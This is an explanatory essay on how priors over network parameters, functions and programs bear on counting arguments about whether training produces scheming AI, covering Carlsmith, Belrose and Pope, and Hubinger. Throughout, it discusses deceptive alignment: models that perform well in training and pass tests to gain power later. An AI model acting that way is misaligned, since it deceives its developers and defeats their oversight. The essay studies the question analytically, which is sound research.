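# Which priors over neural network parameters are meaningful for reasoning about learned goals

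## Parameters, functions and goals, and how a prior on one becomes a prior on the next

A prior over neural network parameters is a probability distribution over the possible values of a network's weights and biases, fixed before any training data are used. Statisticians use such priors to work out how far to trust a network's predictions. Some writers on AI risk also rely on them, often without stating one, when they argue that training will probably give an AI system a certain sort of goal because most networks, or the simplest ones, have goals of that sort. But "most" has no meaning for an infinite set without a way to measure it, and the candidate measures disagree, sometimes by a factor of more than fifty, even for a model small enough to work out by hand.

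### From parameters to behaviour

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are weights, which multiply the signals that pass from one layer to the next, and biases, which shift them. Once the parameters have fixed values, the formula computes a single function, such as one that maps pixels to a label or a stretch of text to probabilities for the next word.

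Training usually starts from random parameters. The engineer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the training data, and runs gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss and η sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random sample of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

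Gradient descent moves through parameter space, the set of all settings of the weights and biases, but people care about the resulting function, which is a point in function space, the set of input-output mappings. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) defined the parameter-function map M, which takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged. With the common ReLU neurons, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, so does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. A single function can therefore occupy a whole region or surface in parameter space, and some functions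 occupy far more of it than others.

The loss depends only on what the network does with the training data, so two functions that agree on every training example have the same loss, even if they differ everywhere else. Langosco and colleagues (2023) produced a well-known case, which came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, and the network learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Both policies fit the training levels perfectly. Randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix the problem.

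Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour one solution over others that also fit the training data, and arguments from priors are attempts to say something about it in advance. The argument here is that among networks that do well in training, those with goal G are more probable, so we should expect G. Its best-known use concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later for some other goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that if good performance in training is a useful step towards power, then "a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming", whereas a non-schemer needs a much more specific goal to perform as well. Carlsmith compares the number "and/or 'measure'" of the two kinds of goals, and warns that the comparison can mislead anyone who neglects how strongly training selects among them. When the possibilities form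 a continuum, counting them settles nothing, so the argument has to rest on the measure.

### Two senses of "prior"

People in this debate use the word "prior" for two different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates, among other concepts, an agent's degree of confidence, or credence, from a physical probability, which belongs to a system in the world whatever anyone thinks about it. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25%, given certain assumptions about the AI and its training, and calls this a subjective probability, meaning a credence. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) instead measured how often SGD arrives at a given function, typically by training between ten thousand and a million networks from different random starting points.

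One can criticise a credence as unreasonable, but no single training run refutes it. A distribution of outcomes, by contrast, is a fact about a process, so anyone with enough computing power can check it.

In machine learning, the same normal distribution often serves as both a Bayesian prior over weights and a random initializer. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two by their effect on training. A Bayesian network learns a distribution over weights instead of a single value for each, and its prior constrains the weights throughout training. In an ordinary network, the initializer only sets the starting values, and training can move the weights well outside their initial range.

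Much of the dispute depends on which sense a writer has in mind. Suppose someone says that most networks that do well in training are schemers. To defend this as a forecast of how training runs turn out, they need evidence that training picks networks in roughly the assumed proportions, but to defend it as a starting credence, they need only justify the chosen measure. An objection that defeats the forecast may therefore not defeat the credence. The usual justification for the measure is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to rank.

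### Carrying a prior from one space to another

Start with the easy case, in which two sets of coordinates describe the same models one for one. Write θ for the old coordinates and ψ for the new. A density is probability per unit of volume, so where the new coordinates stretch a region the density has to thin out to match:

p(ψ) = p(θ) · |det(∂θ/∂ψ)|

This is the change-of-variables rule. The last factor is the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new, and it converts small volumes in the new coordinates to volumes in the old ones. For example, if u is uniform on [−1, 1], with density 1/2, and a = u³, then the derivative of u with respect to a is 1/(3|a|^(2/3)). So a has density 1/(6|a|^(2/3)), which grows without bound as a approaches zero. Half the values of u lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and cubing compresses them into the interval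 from −0.125 to 0.125.

Changing coordinates like this, which is called reparameterization, is routine. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give the example of weight normalization, which describes a set of weights by its length and direction. They also note, as a pathology, that after a change of coordinates a prior density can put low probability on a region that had high probability in the original space.

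If one applies the rule correctly, though, the probability of every event stays the same. The trouble comes from assuming a uniform distribution in the old coordinates and then separately assuming one in the new coordinates, which is easy to miss because these are two different priors that are both called "uniform".

Going from parameters to functions, the map is no longer one-to-one, so there is no single exchange rate to apply and one has to add up instead. The probability of a function is the total prior probability of every parameter setting that computes it:

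P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the induced prior on functions. When functions form a continuum, the same calculation gives the probability of a range of functions instead of a single one. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that once the architecture is fixed, any prior on the weights induces one on functions. The same paper finds weight priors hard to interpret because networks have so many more parameters than they need.

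Mingard and colleagues read this integral in both of the senses above, as a Bayesian prior over functions and as the probability that a network computes f at initialization. They use a separate symbol for the probability that the optimizer ends up at f, and they set out to measure whether the two probabilities agree.

For a small enough network, one can sample the induced prior. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output, or about 2,000 parameters. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 possible functions from its inputs to its output. The researchers drew parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally probable, each would have had a probability of about 3 in 10^39, and almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The observed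 frequencies instead follow a curve that gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. The common functions were all simple, even though complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

Switching the parameter distribution between Gaussian and uniform, or changing its width, had very little effect on that curve of probabilities by rank. This gives some support for ignoring the choice of parameter prior, but I wouldn't rely on it much, because all of those distributions are simple ones defined in the same coordinates, the weights themselves. The curve can also stay the same while individual functions change rank.

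Mingard and colleagues condition the induced prior on a perfect fit to the training set S. Any function that mislabels a training example gets probability zero, and the functions that fit keep their relative odds, so P(f|S)/P(g|S) = P(f)/P(g) for any two functions f and g that fit. Whatever this calculation implies about behaviour on new inputs, beyond what the data determine, therefore comes from the prior.

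A prior over functions gives a prior over goals in the same way, provided there is a rule that assigns each function a goal or none. The probability of goal G is then the total probability of the functions assigned G. Whether any such rule exists is a separate, hard question.

### A line with an uncertain slope

The model f(x) = abx is a network with one input, one output and two weights, a and b, applied in sequence. It computes a straight line through the origin with slope c = ab. A joint prior on a and b therefore determines the prior probability that the slope lies within 0.01 of zero.

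Under a uniform prior on the slope itself, from −1 to 1, the favourable interval has probability 1%, because its length is 0.02 out of a total of 2.

Now put the uniform prior on the weights, with a and b independent and each uniform on [−1, 1]. Signs make no difference, so treat |a| and |b| as uniform on [0, 1], and write ε for 0.01. With probability ε, |a| is at most ε, and then the product is small enough whatever b is. If |a| has some larger value s, then |b| must be at most ε/s, which has probability ε/s. Adding up over s gives

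ε + ∫ (ε/s) ds, with s running from ε to 1, which equals ε(1 − ln ε).

At ε = 0.01 this is 0.01 × 5.605, or about 5.6%. The (a, b) pairs that give nearly flat lines fill a band around the two axes of the square of possible pairs, and the band widens near where the axes cross.

For the last version, let a = u³ and b = v³, with u and v independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. The slope is now (uv)³, which is within 0.01 of zero exactly when |uv| is at most the cube root of 0.01, about 0.215. Applying the formula just derived to uv, with 0.215 in place of ε, gives a probability of 0.215 × 2.535, or about 55%.

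All three cases have the same set of functions, the lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, and in each case the prior is uniform in some coordinates. If "nearly flat" were the goal G of the argument, G would be unlikely under a uniform prior on the slope but more likely than not under a uniform prior on u and v.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two such priors are. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it depends on their order. If p is the prior on the slope that uniform weights produce and q is a uniform prior on the slope, KL(p‖q) is 0.42 and KL(q‖p) is 0.58. Rewriting both distributions in the same new coordinates doesn't change the divergence, because both densities are rescaled by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

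| Uniform prior on | Slope within 0.01 of zero | Slope within 0.001 of zero | KL divergence to a uniform slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| the slope c | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| the weights a and b | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.42 |
| the cube roots u and v | 55% | 33% | 3.32 |

Philosophers discuss a closely related example. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a side is under half a foot is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether one spreads the probability evenly over length, face area or volume.

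It is fair to object that nobody initializes a network with the cubes of uniform numbers. Mingard and colleagues remark that the exact parameter distribution does not affect P(f) much "for reasonable choices", at least in ReLU networks. But the cubes' density, 1/(6|a|^(2/3)), is a valid distribution on a weight, so excluding it as unreasonable requires a reason. The increase from 1% to 5.6% requires only a slope that is a product of two weights and does not depend on using cubes.

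A model trained on very little data shows how the two senses of "prior" differ. Suppose an engineer trains the model on a single example, x = 0 and y = 0. Every slope fits it perfectly, so the gradient is zero everywhere and training leaves the slope at its random starting value. Over many runs, the share of nearly flat lines will be 1%, 5.6% or 55%, and the engineer can find out which by reading the code that draws the starting numbers. Someone who knows only that the model is a line through the origin has no such code to read and has to defend a choice of coordinates on other grounds. With a second example, x = 1 and y = 1, only c = 1 fits perfectly, so the choice of coordinates stops mattering. Priors matter when the training data leave the model's behaviour undetermined, as they do most in situations unlike training.

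Coordinates also affect the path training takes, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out for gradient descent in general. In the cubed model, a small gradient step on u moves a about 9u⁴ times as far as a step on a itself with the same learning rate. At u = 0.1 that factor is 0.0009, so a weight that starts near zero hardly moves.

### Five views and three questions

Belrose and Pope reject the inference from "more networks have property X" to "the trained network will probably have X", arguing that counting possible outcomes does not show which ones training is likely to produce. Some of their critics keep the counting argument but apply it to programs or parameter settings instead of functions. The standard weighting for programs is the universal prior, the distribution over outputs of a universal computer fed random bits, which favours outputs that short programs can produce. Other researchers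 use the initialization distribution, from which the code draws the starting parameters. Another candidate, the Jeffreys prior from statistics, does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so it gives the same answers whether one works with a weight or its cube root. Some researchers would instead specify a prior over functions and derive the prior over parameters from it. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) calls priors over functions more intuitive and often more meaningful than priors over parameters.

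These views differ partly over matters of fact. If training finds functions in proportion to the volume of parameter space they occupy, a prior over parameters can help predict what training will produce. Otherwise, the prior is at best a starting credence. A probability distribution over functions may or may not yield one over goals. Developers also often start training from a pretrained model, whose parameters come from earlier training rather than a fresh random draw, so it is unclear which of these priors, if any, still applies.

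## The view that counting possible outcomes says nothing about what training produces

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training rewards its actions. Carlsmith describes several kinds of model that would do well. One wants gold coins in the episode, as the developers intended. Another wants something so closely tied to the coins that pursuing it also collects them, and a third wants the reward itself. These models all need fairly specific goals. But a schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because any such goal may give it a reason to collect coins now and gain power later. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so other things equal we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

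Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully trust it. The last step assumes either that SGD is about equally likely to select any individual model that does well, or that we know so little about which models it favors that we should reason as if it were. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob might prefer one cuisine, the number of restaurants is much weaker evidence of where he ate, and we may be tempted to spread our credence evenly over cuisines instead.

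Selection can also outweigh a large difference in counts. Factories reliably build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. Carlsmith imagines that schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of goals that remain possible. A hundred steps' worth of selection would then cancel the imbalance, and training might take more than a million steps. The numbers are made up, and the example only helps if something in training favours non-schemers, but it shows that a huge ratio is, by itself, weak evidence about which goals training will produce.

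Carlsmith is moved by a looser version, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training won't select one. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". The argument still depends partly on the number of goals. A model could also behave well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility as much weight, since only one odd goal leads to it.

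### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope begin their reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalizes beyond its training data has to implement a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits (fits the training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on inputs it hasn't seen. So there are "more" overfitting networks, and other things equal, SGD should produce one. Before deep learning took off, many people did expect models with more parameters than data points to overfit.

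Their numbers come from a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add 4-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible mappings from inputs to outputs, or about 10^430,100,828. Writing down one mapping would take about 179 megabytes. The training set contained 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the mappings answer all of them correctly.

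Trained networks generalize on this task, even though nearly all of these mappings are useless on new problems. A mapping picked at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given new sum right, so it would typically solve about 5,000 of the 100 million. Belrose and Pope found the share that solves more than half too small for standard high-precision software to compute, but it can be estimated with logarithms at roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million.

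Counting also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can express more functions and most of the extra ones are bad. But when engineers scale the initialization and learning rate to match the width, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never worse. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that generalize badly, so an inability to represent the bad functions can't explain this result.

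This failure is decisive, and it comes from assuming that all mappings are equally probable. Under that assumption, the answers to different addition problems are independent, so 992 correct sums carry no information about the next one. The philosopher Michael Huemer discusses the same distribution in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), in connection with the problem of induction. If a process always yields either A or B, and every sequence of results is equally probable, then the probability of another A is still 1/2 after any unbroken run of A's. If every proportion of A's is equally probable instead, the probability after i A's in a row is (i + 1)/(i + 2), so a run of 98 makes the next A 99% probable. Both priors are uniform, one over sequences and the other over proportions, but only the prior over proportions allows learning from experience.

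A uniform prior over functions therefore rules out generalization regardless of any facts about neural networks, so its failure is limited evidence about other priors. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose arguments are among the essay's targets, objected that functions are the wrong things to count.

Belrose and Pope think the parody works just as well against the hazy argument. It seems a model could overfit in many ways and still do well in training, so the same reasoning would have given overfitting substantial weight, but the evidence went against it. After rejecting several other arguments for scheming, they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

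### What counts as one possibility

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which they think is false. Coins and dice seem to support it because people make them to have equally likely outcomes. Even a die violates the principle if one divides the outcomes more finely. A die tumbles about three axes as it falls, and if every final orientation were equally probable, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

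Dividing the outcomes more coarsely is no better. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives the example of a book of unknown colour. If red gets a probability of 1/2 because the book is either red or not red, then black and blue each get 1/2 by the same reasoning, and the three probabilities add up to more than 1.

Most people would say that "red or not red" is a silly way to divide up colours. That objection doesn't apply to the cube factory example, which Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* credits to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, because side length, face area and volume are all sensible quantities to spread probability over.

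Counting the parameter settings a computer can represent is still a choice of measure, one set by a hardware standard. Carlsmith points out that a real machine has only finitely many possible settings, so a literal count is available, but computers space their numbers unevenly. In the standard 32-bit format, about 95% of the numbers between 0 and 1 are smaller than 0.01, and in the standard 16-bit format about 55% are. For f(x) = abx, with both weights between −1 and 1, counting 32-bit settings gives a nearly flat line a probability of more than 99%, compared with 5.6% for weights spread evenly over the interval.

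The oldest of these puzzles is Joseph Bertrand's, from 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle of radius R is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The triangle's sides lie at distance R/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its distance from the centre is less than R/2.

- Spread the chord's distance from the centre evenly between 0 and R, and the answer is 1/2.
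- Pick the two endpoints evenly around the circumference, and it is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
- Spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle, and it is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall inside a circle of half the radius.

### Can symmetry choose the answer?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought that Bertrand's problem does have a single solution. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he recasts it as tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes reasons that if the question has a definite answer, it can't depend on either.

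This turns out to be a strong requirement. Let r be the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint. For the answer to be the same for smaller circles inside the original one, the density of midpoints per unit area must have the form

f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive number q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Evenly spread distances correspond to q = 1 and evenly spread midpoints to q = 2. Evenly spread endpoints don't fit the formula for any q, so that assumption could hold for at most one size of circle. Next, shift the circle slightly sideways. The same straws have to produce the same distribution of chords on the shifted circle, and only q = 1 passes this test. The answer is 1/2.

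Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution. Jaynes argues that any other distribution would have to differ from one circle to the next, and nobody tossing straws from that height has the skill to produce one. In his view, we can safely be indifferent between problems that our information doesn't distinguish, though indifference between events is dangerous.

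The method has limits. Jaynes could not see how to apply it to another old puzzle, about the proportion of wine in a mixture of wine and water. Alon Drory has also disputed the solution for chords. *Failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes Drory's conclusion that the same three symmetries (rotation, scaling and shifting) can yield any of the three classical answers.

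For a neural network, one would need symmetries that determine how probability is divided among functions. Familiar symmetries, such as swapping neurons or rescaling their weights, can't do that because they leave the function unchanged. For example, in f(x) = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the slope ab the same, so a prior that respects this kind of rescaling can still favour any slopes.

Some symmetries turn one function into another. In the addition task, for example, we could treat all 19,999 answers to every problem as interchangeable. Only the uniform prior over mappings stays the same under every such relabelling, and results from trained networks contradict that prior. A more limited symmetry might give a better prior, but choosing one would require knowing which functions training is equally likely to produce, which is what the prior was supposed to help us work out.

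Jaynes's link between symmetry and frequency also does not hold here, because it depends on a lack of control over the outcome. Jaynes concedes that a precise enough machine could toss straws to produce any chosen distribution, and a training run, with its fixed architecture, data and optimizer, looks more like that machine than like a person dropping straws.

### Can explanation choose it?

Huemer proposes keeping the principle of indifference but applying it only to the most basic variables, those that explain the others. Suppose Sue took between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over durations, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over average speeds. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* favours 2/3, because her speed determined how long the trip took, not the other way round.

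Another of Huemer's examples resembles the case of AI goals. Someone has built a conscious brain and put it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Huemer gives pain a probability of 2.5%, because 100,000 of the 4 million states are painful and the brain's physical state determines what it feels. Dividing the possibilities equally among pain, pleasure and neither would instead give pain a probability of 1/3.

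By the same reasoning, if a neural network has its goals because of its weights, we shouldn't treat its possible goals as equally likely. We should instead spread probability evenly over the weights, or over whatever explains them. But a weight and its cube root carry the same information and neither explains the other, so Huemer's rule doesn't determine which of the two should get the even spread. Huemer allows that the probability may be indeterminate in such cases.

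The trained weights themselves result from the starting weights, the data and the order in which training used the data. The engineer's code specifies the distribution from which the computer draws the starting weights, so there is little need to assign probabilities by indifference at that level. Applying Huemer's rule there means finding out what training does to that known distribution.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's restriction, but they discuss it because it looks like the best way to defend the argument about scheming while rejecting the parody about overfitting. The restriction would achieve this only if a network's goals explained its behaviour, and they think talk of goals just summarizes behaviour.

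### How much the failure on overfitting proves

Carlsmith more or less accepted the parody, agreeing that hazy counting would have put substantial credence on overfitting but arguing that this was reasonable before anyone had seen the evidence. Someone who knew all about the paradoxes of indifference but nothing about trained networks shouldn't have been astonished if SGD had overfitted. Spreading credence widely when ignorant often means giving weight to things that turn out false.

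In Carlsmith's extension of the restaurant analogy, Bob's town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Last week Bob could have gone to any of a thousand cinemas, but he played golf on one of a hundred courses. It isn't obvious that his choosing golf should much change our guess about where he will eat dinner.

This seems right as a defence of a starting credence. A critic who thinks a high credence in overfitting was unreasonable from the outset needs another way to assign probabilities under the same ignorance, and the paradoxes don't provide one.

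The analogy understates the evidence against counting, though. Golf and dinner are different sorts of choice, whereas overfitting and scheming both concern how SGD chooses among functions that fit the training data. The addition result is more like learning that Bob walked past a thousand Chinese restaurants to have lunch at a Mexican one. Carlsmith allows for evidence of this kind, but asks what property SGD is supposed to prefer and whether schemers lack it. Good scores on unseen test data don't settle this, because a capable schemer would also answer the test questions correctly to look good. The successes that Belrose and Pope cite would therefore be much the same whether or not training tends to produce schemers.

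In a discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* after the release of GPT-5, Steven Byrnes argued that nearly any goal is compatible with good training performance in a model that understands its situation and can plan, because scheming serves nearly any goal. The network in the coin game could not scheme, so the ease of correcting it is weak evidence about models that can. Byrnes also granted that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think this sort of scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

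The reviewer cut the essay's rating from +9 to +1 in response to Byrnes's reply, but also raised a question that defenders of counting still need to answer, which is what counting adds once some possibilities are much more probable than others. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

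Gyges's more recent *Counting Arguments and AI* is harsher. It compares the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to creationist calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance. Those calculations treat evolution as a single random draw, but selection accumulates small changes, and new proteins resemble old ones. For example, the human proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% alike. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds at random from all possible ones.

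That is a good answer to anyone who infers catastrophe from the size of the space of possible minds. It is weaker against Carlsmith, who counts only models that already do well in training. Natural selection favors working proteins over broken ones, but reward, by hypothesis, doesn't favor an honest model over a successful schemer. Something else has to determine which one training produces. Human training data may well do so, but that needs its own evidence.

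Let w be our credence that training picks functions in proportion to their number, and suppose that a schemer would then be practically certain. Let s be the probability of a schemer if training instead favors some functions for other reasons. The total probability of a schemer is w + (1 − w)s. With the illustrative values w = 0.5 and s = 0.2, this is 60%. The addition result reduces w to almost zero, which leaves 20%. The strict argument therefore fails when read as a claim about functions. The hazy argument still gives a reason not to set s near zero out of pure ignorance, but it doesn't determine s.

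The failure of the strict argument doesn't establish Belrose and Pope's figure either. To reach 0.1%, s must be 0.001 or less, which requires positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. Belrose and Pope briefly offer some. For instance, networks tend towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues that it could get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith agrees that such evidence, if it holds up, could quickly outweigh anything inferred from counting.

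## The view that one should count programs or parameter settings, not functions

Evan Hubinger agrees that a uniform prior over functions predicts overfitting, but takes this as a reason to drop that prior rather than to stop counting. In the comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger set a puzzle to show where the parody goes wrong. In the puzzle, some data points lie on a line. The argument is that there is only one way to implement the line, while a program that memorizes the points can output anything elsewhere, so there are more memorizing programs and we should expect memorization.

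Hubinger answers that the first step is false. A huge number of programs compute the same line, including the shortest one padded with comments or other bits that do nothing, and a count of programs has to include them all. A shorter program leaves more room for padding, so programs for the line can easily outnumber those for the memorizers.

Hubinger also made a weaker objection, that counts over functions are generally not well defined. The addition task has a finite number of possible mappings, so a uniform distribution over them is well defined. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made much the same point in the thread. The objection is stronger for functions of continuous inputs, where there is no obvious uniform distribution. But Hubinger's argument doesn't depend on it, because a prior that predicts overfitting is a bad prior for networks that generalize, even if it is well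 defined. Some functions take up far more of parameter space than others, so a usable count has to be over parameter settings or the algorithms they implement.

### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger (2022) gave the best-known version of such a count in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He assumes training so thorough that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to do well. Several kinds of model could meet that standard, and he explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values exactly. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows it to the letter because he fears hell. Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively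 aligned (schemers).

There is essentially one Christ, since only one set of values matches God's. There are more Luthers, because many equivalent copies and readings of the Bible would work. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, provided the concern is long-term.

Hubinger offers this as a first estimate of how many bits it takes to specify a model. Each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so a class that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes 10 bits. The more concrete version splits a model into a world model, a procedure for optimizing, and an objective. Every kind of model needs much the same world model and procedure, so the difference in bits comes from the objective. A Christ must contain a full description of what the developers want. A Luther needs a reliable pointer to it, which can also be hard to specify. A Pascal needs only the simplest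 long-term goal, whose length stays the same however complicated the developers' wishes become. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model is the simplest if those wishes are complicated enough.

The talk measures the problem by how many bits "underwater" we are. With a 10-bit disadvantage, an aligned model is about a thousand times less probable than a deceptive one, and a modest change to training might overcome that. With a 10,000-bit disadvantage, developers might have to rebuild their training methods from scratch. Hubinger thought it unclear which is closer to the truth.

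The bit count applies only if training ends up at much the same solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger made a separate argument, about the steps of training, for the case where the path matters. Deceptive models also have to do extra reasoning each time they run, to work out that playing along serves their goal, so a preference for fast algorithms would count against them. But Hubinger expected developers to move away from such a preference, because the smallest networks that fit their training data exactly tend to generalize worst.

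### From coin flips to short programs

The standard way to turn bits into probabilities is the universal prior. It starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program written on its input tape. Fill the tape with fair coin flips. The chance that it begins with one particular program of ℓ bits is 1/2 multiplied by itself ℓ times, or 2^(−ℓ). If the machine reads only as far as the program requires, no complete program is the beginning of another, so no tape counts twice and the probabilities add up:

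P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that output x.

Some tapes keep the machine running forever, so these probabilities total less than 1 and are rescaled. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. That program alone gives x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)).

Under this formula, a class of N programs, each L bits long, has weight N × 2^(−L), so doubling the number of programs increases the weight as much as shortening each by one bit. A single 20-bit program has about a thousand times the weight of a thousand 40-bit programs combined. This is why Hubinger could go from counting Pascals to comparing the simplest Pascal with the simplest Christ.

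Belrose objected that a prior with an exponential preference for short programs isn't indifferent. Hubinger replied that the only assumption is that each bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the preference follows from that. They are describing the same prior, which is uniform over tapes but very uneven over the functions they compute.

For example, suppose a toy machine has a five-bit tape and computes one of the 16 functions from two input bits to one output bit. If the tape starts with 0, the machine always outputs the second bit on the tape and ignores the last three. If the tape starts with 1, the other four bits list the outputs for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. All 32 tapes are equally likely. "Always 0" comes from the eight tapes that start with 00 and the one that lists four zeros, so its probability is 9/32. "Always 1" also has probability 9/32, and each of the other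 14 functions has probability 1/32.

Suppose the training data then show an output of 0 for the inputs 00 and 01. Four functions fit these data. Nine tapes produce "always 0", and one tape produces each of the other three. One of those three also outputs 0 for the input 10, so the machine's prior gives a 0 there a probability of 10/12, or 83%. A uniform prior over functions would still give 50%.

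### The choice of machine

We can build a second machine that treats its short tapes differently. A tape starting with 00 makes it copy the first input bit, and one starting with 01 makes it output the opposite of that bit. Tapes starting with 1 work as before.

| Prior | "Always 0" | "Copy the first input bit" | Output 0 for input 10, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over functions | 6% | 6% | 50% |
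| Uniform over tapes, first machine | 28% | 3% | 83% |
| Uniform over tapes, second machine | 3% | 28% | 17% |

Both machines can compute all 16 functions, and both priors treat every tape alike, yet they make opposite predictions from the same data.

Universal machines can disagree in the same way as these non-universal toys, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Any universal machine U can run the programs of another machine V if it first reads an interpreter for V. If the interpreter takes c bits, then K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x, where c depends on the two machines but not on x.

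This is reassuring for prediction, because a poorly chosen machine adds at most a fixed number of bits of error, which matters less as data accumulate. It helps much less with goals, because if a schemer and an aligned model fit the training data equally well, the data don't change the prior odds between them. Suppose that one goal is 10 bits simpler than another on U, and that an interpreter between U and V takes 100 bits in either direction. On V, the same goal could be anywhere from 210 bits simpler than the other to 190 bits more complex. Carlsmith notes that discussions of complexity often dismiss the constant, and doubts that doing so is safe here.

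An example from Carlsmith shows how the choice could determine which goal is more probable. In it, a model stores its concepts in a numbered database, and a goal is an instruction to pursue whatever is stored at a given address. If the developers' intended goal is at address 12,634 and a goal that would motivate scheming is among the first hundred, the scheming goal is about 7 bits shorter, and so about 126 times as probable under a prior of this kind. If the database is instead numbered so that concepts prominent in training come first, the intended goal may be the shorter one.

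Choosing a machine is much like choosing coordinates. A prior can be uniform over one machine's tapes or another's, just as it can be uniform over a line's slope or over its weights. One advantage of programs is that the invariance theorem bounds the ratio between the probabilities two universal machines assign to any function, whereas the ratio between uniform priors in two coordinate systems can grow without limit on smaller and smaller intervals. But a bound of 2^100 is not much help in comparing two goals.

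### How much simpler would a schemer be?

People mean different things by "simple", and Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count how many of the network's own parameters the algorithm uses, because training has a limited number of parameters to allocate. People also sometimes call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this trivial sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If "schemers are simple" means only this, it restates the claim that schemers are probable and can't support it.

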